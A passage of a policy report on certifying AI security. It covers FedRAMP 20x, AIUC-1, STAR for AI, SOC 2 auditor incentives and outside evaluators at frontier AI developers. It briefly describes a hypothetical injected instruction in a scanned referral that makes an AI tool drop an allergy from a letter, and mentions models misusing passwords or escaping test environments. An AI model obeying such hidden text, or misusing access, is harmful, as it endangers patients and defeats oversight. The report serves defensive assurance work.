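FedRAMP has also tried to replace much of its paperwork with a constant supply of data. Under its traditional process, a cloud provider writes hundreds of pages about its controls and an assessor reviews them each year. FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, instead sets security outcomes, such as strong logins and encrypted connections. The provider uses software to check its systems against these outcomes repeatedly and produce machine-readable results. An independent assessor examines whether those checks work.

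FedRAMP tried this first with low-risk services in 2025 and began a second pilot, for moderate-risk services, that November. It planned to open the route more widely during 2026. In August 2025 it had also decided to prioritise AI assistants that federal staff would use in their daily work, so AI companies were among those likely to benefit most.

For ordinary security, this is better than an annual visit. If somebody at the letter company switches off two-factor login, the hospital could know within a week. A small company that runs everything in a large provider's cloud can also collect much of the data automatically once somebody has built the checks.

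Automated checks work less well for the model. Software can confirm that the input filter is on and that the tool has permission to open only one record, but not that the filter will stop an attack nobody has tried yet. A passing result every morning might even make the hospital overconfident. The data should therefore include facts such as the model's version, the tools it can use, the actions it took and the date of the last adaptive test. AIUC advises against relying on a model's written explanation of its reasoning, because the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. AIUC prefers records of what the system read, which tools it used and who approved the action.

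### After an incident

A successful attack is the clearest sign that a certificate may be out of date. Certifiers already have the powers they need to respond. TÜV India's *Suspension and Withdrawal of Certification*, which covers schemes outside AI, allows the certifier to suspend or withdraw a certificate, or reduce its scope, when a client fails to meet the requirements.

But a company can meet every requirement and still suffer an attack. If companies lost their certificates after any incident, those that looked hardest for incidents would lose theirs first, which would discourage the others from looking. Suppose a hidden instruction in a scanned referral causes a draft letter to omit an allergy, and a doctor notices the omission. AIUC would call this a near miss, since the doctor prevented the harm. The letter company should be able to report it without risking its business.

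A scheme could instead require a report within a few days, suspend only the affected function, and have a tester check the fix. The company would keep its drafting certificate while it repaired the handling of scans. The scheme would withdraw certificates only from companies that hid an incident or failed to fix its cause. AIUC-1 gives customers, regulators and vendors as examples of whom to notify after a breach. It doesn't include AIUC, the scheme owner, which needs this information to protect everyone else.

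The scheme owner could remove the patient's details from the scanned letter, send it to every certified company with a similar tool, and give each two weeks to test the tool on it and report the result. This would check all of them for the problem behind one hospital's near miss, at a tiny fraction of the cost of another full round.

### How fast is too fast?

More frequent testing soon becomes poor value. Suppose a round of outside tests costs £10,000 and reliably finds any fault that has appeared since the last one. With one round a year, a fault lasts 26 weeks on average before the tester finds it. Quarterly rounds reduce this to six and a half weeks for another £30,000 a year, or around £1,500 for each week saved. Monthly rounds reduce it to about two weeks for a further £80,000 a year, or more than £18,000 for each additional week saved.

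Even the quarterly schedule would cost the fifteen-person letter company about £2,700 per employee. For a tool that only drafts, one full round a year plus small tests after important changes would probably protect patients better than four identical rounds. Quarterly tests are easier to justify for an agent that can move money or change prescriptions.

Changing the standard creates different problems. Moras welcomes AIUC-1's quarterly updates because Cursor has to meet a higher bar at each new evaluation. A large software company can employ somebody to follow those updates, but a small one may finish building a control just as the wording changes. Two certificates from the same year may also refer to different versions of the standard, so each should at least name the version that the assessor used.

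Even a frequently revised standard can be out of date. The July 2026 release still gives NIST's 2023 classification of attacks as an example to follow, although NIST published a new edition in March 2025. AIUC cites the newer edition elsewhere in the same submission.

Resilient Cyber argues that an assessment at one moment tells a buyer almost nothing about how an agent will behave six months later. This applies to the agent's resistance to new attacks, but much less to whether the company separates its customers' data or has someone in charge of incidents. The scheme owner can therefore update the two kinds of requirement on different schedules. It could change the list of controls once a year and give companies six months' notice, because controls take time to build. It could add new attacks to the tests at any time without notice, because real attacks also come without warning.

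## How much should a scheme publish?

By the end of an assessment, the assessor knows which of the letter company's controls failed, how many attacks the tool withstood and which parts nobody examined. The scheme owner's rules determine how much of this the hospital sees. If it sees too little, it can't tell a careful supplier from one that barely passed, but publishing too much may lead suppliers to avoid the scheme or write answers that commit them to nothing.

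### From a logo to public findings

A scheme owner can choose among at least six forms of disclosure, or combine several. The table lists them from least to most open.

| What the scheme releases | Example for the letter tool | What the hospital can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A badge | A logo on the company's website | Whether to keep the company on a list of possible suppliers |
| A certificate with its scope | The tool's name, its version and the dates | Whether the assessment covered the product it wants to buy |
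| A score | 84, where the pass mark is 83 | Whether the tool passed comfortably, and how it compares with others in the scheme |
| A report under confidentiality | Each failed control, and how the assessor tested it | Whether the gaps matter for its patients, and what to demand in the contract |
| A public questionnaire | The company's own answer on every control | Which suppliers to contact, before it has spoken to any of them |
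| Public findings | What the assessor found and which attacks succeeded | All of the above, and outsiders can check its reasoning |

A confidential report can be more reliable than a public questionnaire, although few people can read it. An assessor has tested what is in the report, while the company may have written every questionnaire answer without an outside check.

An audit's scope matters even for a well-known product. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft expanded the certified management system behind Copilot from two AI systems to three by adding Copilot Studio. Before that, a Copilot Studio customer who trusted a badge would have relied on an audit that did not cover the product.

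### STAR for AI, a public register

Among the main schemes, only STAR for AI publishes its results in a public register by default. A company enters the register by answering a questionnaire of yes-or-no questions based on the AI Controls Matrix, with 320 questions in the current version (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The company also explains how it implements each control and how it divides responsibility with the customer.

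A company that publishes its answers gets Level 1, and one that also passes the automated scoring service, Valid-AI-ted, gets a badge. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) describes the original version of this service, for cloud companies. The company receives the graded report privately, and a company that isn't an Alliance member can resubmit up to ten times. So buyers see a pass but no score, even on a public register, and resubmitting can help a company learn which wording earns the badge.

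Level 2 adds an outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four routes to Level 2: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both standards together, or a SOC 2 report. All four require a questionnaire that has been through the automated check.

The requirements for STAR for AI Level 2 have changed since it launched in November 2025. At first, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a software-scored questionnaire were enough. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025), a company could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them.

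The Cloud Security Alliance now has certification bodies assess the matrix's controls as part of the ISO audit. Its October guide, *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), also requires the auditor to submit the entry. This is a clear improvement, but a Level 2 entry from 2025 has the same name as a new one backed by stronger evidence.

### What the entries contain

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Program for AI* reports that the registry holds more than 3,400 assessments of cloud providers. The number of AI assessments appears to be far smaller. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach Level 2, and BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that Andesite was only the third, in January 2026. In May, Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* criticised the conspicuous absence of firms that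 sell security tools for AI agents.

The register's pages for Zendesk, Intercom, Trustethica, AI Hub, Anthropic and OpenAI show how much entries differ.

| Entry | What it contains | Date of the AI questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Zendesk, customer service software | Cloud and AI questionnaires, ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, STAR for AI Level 2 | November 2025 |
| Intercom, customer service software | Cloud and AI questionnaires, ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, AIUC-1 certificate | July 2026 |
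| Trustethica, an AI governance tool from a Singapore start-up | AI questionnaire with the automated badge | August 2026 |
| AI Hub, insurance software from OneShield | AI questionnaire without the badge | November 2025 |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | None |
| OpenAI | Cloud questionnaire, listed since April 2024 | None shown |

Trustethica's entry suggests that the letter company could get listed too. The register is less helpful to a hospital trying to check the letter company's model provider. Anthropic's entry shows that Anthropic has a certified management system, but contains no answers about how it protects its models.

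The entries give versions and dates, but not scores or the products an ISO certificate covers. Readers have to open the questionnaires for detail. Qvalia, a listed software company, says anyone can download its full answers without asking.

### How informative are the answers?

The best evidence comes from the register's older cloud questionnaires. *Selecting a Secure Cloud Provider* (Pape, Paci and colleagues, 2020) found that the register listed 733 providers and 690 questionnaires in March 2020. The most common answer was "yes". About half the answers came with a comment, which sometimes explained the answer but at other times contradicted it.

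Companies in the same position also gave opposite answers. When asked whether they gave customers a certain document, some wrote "Yes, upon request" and others wrote "No, only on request". A company could report a control planned for a future date as a "yes" with a starting date or as a "no, not yet". Several companies that used Amazon's cloud gave different answers about controls that Amazon operated for all of them.

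Pape and colleagues then asked 44 students to choose a cloud provider for an imaginary bank. The students had 40 minutes to read the bank's requirements and the questionnaires of two real providers. Overall, 68% chose the provider that two of the researchers had judged better, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The largest group, 26 computer science students in Trento, split almost evenly, while nearly all the students in Frankfurt and Southampton chose the provider the researchers preferred.

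The students' task was easier than the hospital's, because they had only two candidates and somebody had already written down what the bank needed. Even at the students' pace of 20 minutes per provider, the hospital's security officer would need 20 hours to read sixty suppliers' answers, and might still misjudge many of them.

### When silence looks like bad news

Companies might publish their results voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981. Suppose four companies sell letter tools with true security scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30, and a hospital would pay £1,000 per point if it knew the scores. If no company publishes its score, the hospital offers £60,000 for any of the tools, based on the average score of 60.

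The company that scored 90 does better by publishing its score and charging £90,000. The remaining three average 50, so the hospital now offers £50,000 to any company that stays silent. The company that scored 70 therefore publishes, which lowers the offer to £40,000, so the company that scored 50 publishes too. Only the company with the lowest score stays silent, and the hospital can infer that score.

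This argument assumes that publishing is free and truthful, that companies know their own scores, that one scale captures what buyers want, and that buyers notice which companies don't publish. These conditions hold only partly in AI security.

First, proof costs money. If each company has to spend £15,000 to prove its score, the companies that scored 90 and 70 still publish. The company that scored 50 would keep only £35,000, so it stays silent and accepts £40,000. The hospital then pays the same for the two remaining tools, although one is much more secure.

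The letter company also doesn't know its own score, since it didn't know that its filter missed scanned letters. The hospital can't distinguish a company that never ran an attack test from one that paid for a test, failed it and told nobody. Security also can't be measured on one scale, because a tool can resist hidden instructions well and still have an old administrator password. Because so few AI companies are in the register so far, a missing entry means very little.

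A large buyer can supply some of what is missing. If hospitals required every bidder either to publish its latest attack results or to state that it had none, a bidder's failure to do either would suggest that it was withholding results.

### Why a certifier might reveal only a pass

A certifier may have a financial reason to publish little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier without competitors earns most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

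For example, suppose the certifier can measure the same four companies' scores at no cost, and a company buys a certificate whenever it would be at least as well off with one. If the certifier passes every company that scores 30 or more, all four pass. The hospital pays the average, £60,000, for a certified tool. Because all four companies have a certificate, it would suspect the worst of a tool without one and pay only £30,000. Each company therefore gains £30,000 from the certificate, and the certifier can charge all of it.

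| What the certifier publishes | Fee | Who pays | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass for any score of 30 or more | £30,000 | All four | £120,000 |
| Exact scores, with the same fee for everyone | £30,000 | The companies with 90 and 70 | £60,000 |
| Exact scores, with a fee that rises with the score | £60,000, £40,000, £20,000 and nothing | The top three; the last is free | £120,000 |

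With exact scores, the price of an uncertified tool depends on which companies don't apply. At a fee of £30,000, the companies that score 50 and 30 don't apply, so the hospital pays their average, £40,000, for a tool without a certificate. Publishing the score of the company with 70 therefore raises the price of its tool by only £30,000. A higher fee would drive that company away and leave only the company with 90, which would pay at most £40,000. A fee of £20,000 would attract a third company but bring in the same £60,000. The certifier earns £120,000 from the pass, although the hospital can't learn from it which tool is better.

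The last row illustrates a result from *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023). A certifier that can base its fee on the result loses nothing by publishing everything, but one that charges a flat fee has to publish less precise results to earn as much. However, a flat fee avoids giving the certifier a reason to inflate scores, which it would have if it earned more for a 90 than for a 70.

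Lizzeri's model assumes one certifier that measures quality accurately, cares only about profit, and faces buyers who think badly of any company without a certificate. Competition can undo the result, because a rival could offer the best company a published score for £20,000, leaving that company with £70,000 instead of the £30,000 it keeps under the pass-only certificate.

AI security has several competing schemes, some owned by non-profits, but a hospital that names one of them in its tender gives it a small monopoly. *Intermediaries Revisited* argues that mature certification markets end up with a few providers that customers find hard to leave. But most AI companies have no certificate yet, so buyers don't assume the worst of those without one, which limits what any certifier can charge.

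Quality is also fixed in the model, whereas the letter company can improve its tool or let it decline. If tools that score 90 and 30 get the same pass and sell for the same price, the company with the better tool will eventually stop paying for the extra quality.

None of this shows that existing schemes withhold results for profit. HITRUST's pass mark of 83 takes real work to reach, and its reports contain far more than whether a company passed. But companies scoring 84 and 98 can show the same certificate, so a supplier just above the pass mark has little reason to improve unless customers ask for the report.

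### When a pass tells buyers more than a score

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) explain in *Coarse Grades* that even a certifier that wants only to inform the public may do better by awarding a simple pass than an exact grade, because companies can refuse to take part. Few middling companies will pay for a certificate that shows they are middling, but they may pay for the same pass that better companies get.

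In one of their examples, companies' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and applying costs a company as much as it gains when buyers rate its quality 40 points higher. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies above 80 apply, and buyers have to guess the quality of the rest. With a pass mark of 50 and no published scores, half of all companies apply, and the average squared error in buyers' estimates falls by about half. A mixed scheme, with a pass mark of 40 and exact scores published only above 80, roughly halves the error again.

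In this example, publishing exact scores works better than publishing only a pass when applying costs less than about 31 points. A scheme that makes certification cheap can therefore publish more detail.

Eco-labels fit the pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries gave exact grades or used more than a few levels, while all 5 compulsory labels did. AI security certificates are mostly voluntary, so the mixed scheme would suit them well. A regulator that made certification compulsory could publish every score without worrying that companies would opt out.

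### What openness costs

A scheme can publish test results at once and hold back the details of a weakness until the company has fixed it. Reporting that testers made 4,000 attempts in September and none succeeded gives an attacker almost nothing to use, but reporting that a filter does not read scanned images shows attackers how to get past it. The scheme also needs a deadline for publishing these details, since a company could otherwise keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

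Trade secrets need less protection than companies tend to suggest. The hospital needs to know that the letter tool can open only one patient's record, but it doesn't need to know how the company wrote the software that enforces this. Frontier developers, which have more secrets to protect, may keep a right to redact what outside evaluators publish.

Publishing questionnaire answers may do more harm by leading lawyers to make them vague than by helping attackers. A customer who suffers a breach can quote a public answer in court, so lawyers replace "we review access on the first Monday of each month" with "we review access as appropriate". Specific factual questions are harder to answer vaguely. For example, the scheme's operator could ask when the company last tested its tool against hidden instructions, who ran the test, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, rather than whether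 the company does such tests.

Writing the answers takes time too. At 15 minutes each, 320 questions would take one of the letter company's fifteen employees two full weeks. The cloud questionnaire had a short version with 73 questions on the same 16 subjects, and a small AI supplier could answer a similar short version.

### Giving each reader the right amount

In 2023, the British government's CDEI drew a similar lesson from other industries. It found that effective certification schemes were transparent, adaptable and interoperable, but that transparency didn't require publishing everything. Sustainability schemes, for example, focused on explaining their goals and definitions, how they assess companies and what the results mean. CDEI also noted that transparency can conflict with keeping certification cheap, and that some sustainability labels failed because consumers didn't recognise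 them.

The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance listed assessors' limited access to information about AI systems among the market's main difficulties. A scheme should settle what assessors may see before it decides what to make public, because an assessor can't report usefully on model logs they haven't seen.

STAR for AI has made some progress on interoperability. Since July 2026, listed companies have been able to show an AIUC-1 certificate beside their other entries (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). The hospital can find several certificates in one place, but it still has to know what each one covers.

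A short summary in a fixed format would help it more. For the letter tool, the public page might look like this.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Product and limits | Version 4; drafts letters only, from one patient's record at a time |
| Assessment | Outside assessor, March 2026, January edition of the standard |
| Result | 88, with a pass mark of 83 |
| Subjects of failed controls | Staff training; incident records |
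| Latest attack test | September 2026; 4,000 attempts by testers who knew the defences; none succeeded |
| Not assessed | How the provider trained and stores the model |
| What the customer must do | Check every draft; close the accounts of doctors who leave |
| Status | Valid until March 2027; never suspended |

The full report would go to any customer or serious bidder that signs a confidentiality agreement. The supplier shouldn't be able to choose which of them receive it, or it will send the report only to those who won't read it. Details of unfixed weaknesses would go only to the scheme owner and to customers who need them to protect themselves.

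Software can help buyers compare many suppliers. Pape and colleagues designed a system in which a broker classifies each provider's answers once, each customer says which security needs matter most, and the software ranks the providers. *Cyber Security in Cloud* (2021) describes CARAM, a tool that uses the register's answers to estimate the risks of each provider for a particular customer. The customer only has to state how much risk it accepts, which requires no security expertise. But both tools depend on the providers' answers, so a company that exaggerates will rise in the ranking.

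Buyers could also compare results more easily if they knew which results were normal. In *Valid-AI-ted*, the Cloud Security Alliance planned to publish typical scores, common weak controls and comparisons by company size or sector. If these showed that most small suppliers struggle with incident records, the hospital could worry more about a rarer failure.

A scheme can keep failed first attempts private, but it should keep withdrawn certificates in its register, with the date and reason for withdrawal. If it published every failed first attempt, the companies that would learn most from an assessment would be afraid to apply, because they are unsure of their own security. If it hid withdrawn certificates, a hospital could go on relying on one for months.

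## Who pays the assessors, and who checks them?

Everything a scheme publishes about the letter company comes from an assessor that the company probably chose and paid. Suppose an audit costs £10,000 and the company expects to have one every year for five years. An assessor who passes the company can expect to earn £50,000, but one who fails it in the first year may lose the other £40,000 to a more lenient competitor. Even without a bribe, the assessor has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt, and doing so a few times can be enough to pass it.

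A lenient assessor should eventually lose customers, but only if buyers find out about the leniency and stop trusting its reports. The hospital usually looks at the name of the scheme, not the assessor, and most careless suppliers get through any given year without a breach, so leniency can go unnoticed. Researchers have measured what happens in two other markets where the assessed organisation pays the assessor.

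### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. The plant hires an auditor, who measures its pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. The rules for auditors looked strict. Every team needed members with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to renew its licence every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

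Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, went on hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
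- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to raise suspicion than a very low reading. Such false reports were 80% less common under the new arrangement. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced theirs.

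Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on plants that hadn't hired them. So the experiment didn't work by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This matters for scheme owners who rely on exams and qualifications, because Gujarat's auditors were already qualified.

Under the old system, plants that hired their own auditor also paid only about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from the low price that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

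The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, expecting them to depend on each other. For example, a plant can add a side payment to a fixed fee if nobody repeats the readings, and repeat readings achieve little if auditors still need a lenient reputation to get hired. The researchers also raised the money for the fees themselves, so the study doesn't show that companies would accept paying almost twice as much. Assessments of AI controls are also harder to check than chimney readings, which a second engineer can repeat a week later, because two honest assessors may disagree about whether a prompt filter is good enough.

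### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, websites could pay up to $7,999 a year to display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with sites that didn't, using a list of about half a million popular sites. The company SiteAdvisor had tested these sites with software that signed up at each one with a new email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

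| Sites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor found untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the privacy seal of a competitor, BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% |

On these figures, untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have TRUSTe's certification, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing it. The result held after Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type. It also held among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

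Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites have the most to gain from looking safe, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. Fees made this worse, because certifiers were paid for each certificate they issued and nothing for turning an applicant away (Edelman, 2006). TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

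TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both could be true even if the scheme attracted the wrong applicants. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which the rules for TRUSTe's privacy seal did little to restrict. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. But a later case supports the criticism of TRUSTe's checks. In 2014 the company paid $200,000 to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had skipped its yearly review of certified sites more than 1,000 times.

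BBBOnLine took more care over applicants, partly through local offices that knew them. Its result looks better, but it rests on three untrustworthy sites, and among sites with forms or downloads the difference was reversed. Neither difference was statistically significant. Careful certifiers don't necessarily succeed in the market. BBBOnLine was slow, had issued only 631 privacy seals, and later closed the programme to new applicants, while TRUSTe carried on.

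### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 auditors are licensed accountants with a code of ethics, but some now worry about the quality of their colleagues' work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, dozens of software vendors help companies prepare for an audit, and some promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors aren't accountancy firms and can't sign a report, so some refer their customers to accountants who can, often at small firms.

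An auditor who gets clients through a vendor needs to please that vendor. If a vendor sends a small firm 200 clients a year at $5,000 each, it controls $1 million of the firm's annual income. The firm can afford to annoy one client, but perhaps not the vendor. The Journal of Accountancy returned to the subject in April, warning accountants about contracts that let a vendor influence an audit's scope, its timing or the auditor's access to evidence.

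Copied reports are one sign of trouble. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman says of some firms' reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". Schellman has an interest in saying so, because it competes with cheaper firms. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and open it to more companies. Even the critics agree that using software to collect evidence directly from a client's systems is better than gathering dozens of screenshots.

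Two start-ups that rent the same cloud may well have the same controls, so similar reports don't prove that an audit was bad. But it is harder to explain why a payroll bureau and the letter company would have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

A reviewer who reads only one report can't tell that the auditor copied it. Under the accountants' peer review system, accountants from outside a firm periodically examine its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains guidance from May 2026 for reviewers who find warning signs such as unrealistic deadlines. These reviewers may compare several SOC 2 files, often about five, from different partners with each other and with the previous year's. If the work is identical where it should differ, the reviewers will probably find that it breaches professional standards, and the firm may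 have to let an outsider review its finished audits.

Any scheme owner that receives assessors' reports could use software to compare the files for every report at little cost. Peer review has its own conflict of interest, because a firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer. To address this, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has experts re-examine a selection of the reviewers' work.

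The audited company may suffer most from a bad audit. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, points out that if an auditor turns out not to be independent, the report loses its credibility and the auditor's client bears the consequences. The letter company could buy a cheap SOC 2 report in good faith and learn a year later that the hospital won't accept it.

### The dispute over Delve

The best-known case of 2026 concerns Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. In March, an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of its customers alleged in a post, *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), that the company supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before anyone had reviewed the evidence. According to the post, more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months had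 used one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.

Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors tested the controls and issued every final report, and that customers could choose their own auditor. It described the minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and said that reports overlap because companies follow the same standard controls.

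In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits, and stopping any automation that touched the auditors' work. Kaushik also called many of the claims fabricated or taken out of context, and said the evidence pointed to a malicious attacker who had stolen company data, not a genuine whistleblower. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT, where Delve's founders had studied, reported that the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve, which one founder described as "parting ways".

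The most serious allegations remain in dispute, but by Delve's own account, the customer receives a draft report to edit before the auditor tests the controls. A company can reasonably draft the description of its own system, but an auditor who starts from a finished-looking report has to find reasons to change it, and each change delays a customer who was promised speed. A scheme can avoid this problem by having assessors record their test results before anyone drafts the findings.

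As in Gujarat, a buyer could also have asked how anyone could do the work for the price. If deepdelver reports the price correctly, Delve first asked for $15,000 and settled for $6,000, which included SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which testers try to break in. Even if the whole fee had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour.

### A certifier that also sells insurance

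AIUC has more roles than the owner of any other main scheme. It writes AIUC-1, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available, as Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Vendors choose the outside auditors, who have the most room for leniency in the Safety and Society domains, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

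Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage investments paid the agencies to rate them, which contributed to inflated ratings. Duflo and colleagues mention a study comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

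AIUC's founders reply that rating agencies didn't pay when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC loses money if it certifies a dangerous agent and then has to pay the claims. Their argument has some historical support. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped to fund what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because the insurers were paying for the fires.

How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps. Young insurance companies rarely carry large risks alone. They often sell policies backed by a bigger insurer, or pay other insurers to take over part of the risk. Suppose AIUC would earn £20,000 in fees and commission by certifying a careless company whose expected claims are £100,000 higher than a careful one's.

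| AIUC's share of the claims | Extra claims that AIUC pays | Result for AIUC of certifying the careless company |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £100,000 | Loses £80,000 |
| 50% | £50,000 | Loses £30,000 |
| 20% | £20,000 | Breaks even |
| 5% | £5,000 | Gains £15,000 |

In this example, the founders' argument holds only if AIUC keeps more than a fifth of the losses. The insurers who carry the rest have a reason to check AIUC's work, and could stop backing its policies. But serious claims may be rare and take years to settle, and by then AIUC could have certified hundreds more companies.

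The argument also depends on certified companies buying the insurance. If the letter company takes only the certificate, AIUC collects a fee and has no claims to pay. The policy must also cover the harm the hospital cares about. Insurance that pays the letter company's legal costs up to £1 million gives AIUC little reason to worry about a patient who has an allergic reaction and never sues.

Even an insurer that pays every claim itself can issue a weak certificate without losing money, because it can charge a careless company a higher premium. AIUC would then know that the company was a bad risk, but a hospital relying on the certificate would see the same one that careful companies receive. Publishing the premium relative to the amount insured would help reveal the difference, although companies would probably object.

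Having money at stake does not prevent honest mistakes. Before 2008, the American bond insurers MBIA and Ambac guaranteed mortgage investments with their own capital but misjudged the risk. Ambac's parent company went bankrupt in 2010.

AIUC could answer much of this criticism by publishing what share of losses it keeps and how many certificate holders it insures. It could also hand the technical tests to a separate company that doesn't sell insurance, though the tests would then change more slowly when claims reveal a new kind of failure.

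### Outside assessors at the largest AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models have begun to accept outside scrutiny, though mostly on terms they agreed to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

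The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A company can't easily judge whether an auditor is competent without knowing what the auditor will have to check. And since each company hires its own auditor, the conflict of interest is the same as the letter company's, except that a contract with a frontier developer may be worth far more to the auditor.

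Anthropic and OpenAI have also given access to outside researchers who study AI risks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

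Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a developer can decline to renew its agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the usual conflict of interest over fees. But its researchers still need access to the models, and a developer that can withdraw access has similar leverage over them. Even bank examiners can get too close to the banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

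These arrangements probably cover only part of security. The four organisations are known for studying how models behave and work internally. They might find security problems such as a model misusing passwords or escaping from a test environment, but they don't specialise in assessing whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe an employee or copy the model's files. The auditors under the White House accord could cover this if the January standards treat protection against theft as an internal control. In the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, specifications for top-level attack testing ranked as the second most cost-effective priority. Without them, the accord's auditors would have to invent their own tests.

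### Paying and assigning assessors differently

The simplest change is to charge for the assessment instead of the certificate, so that a failed applicant pays as much as a successful one. This removes the problem that Edelman found at TRUSTe, and the scheme loses only a few applicants who don't expect to pass. Assessors still have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again the next year.

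With a central pool, every company pays the scheme owner a set fee, and the scheme owner pays the assessors. The letter company can no longer bargain over the price or threaten to hire a different assessor. The scheme owner has to employ someone to run the pool and set fees that cover a proper assessment. If it sets one fee for all companies, assessors will lose money on complicated systems and may rush those assessments. The pool also moves the conflict of interest to the scheme owner, which may want more certified companies too.

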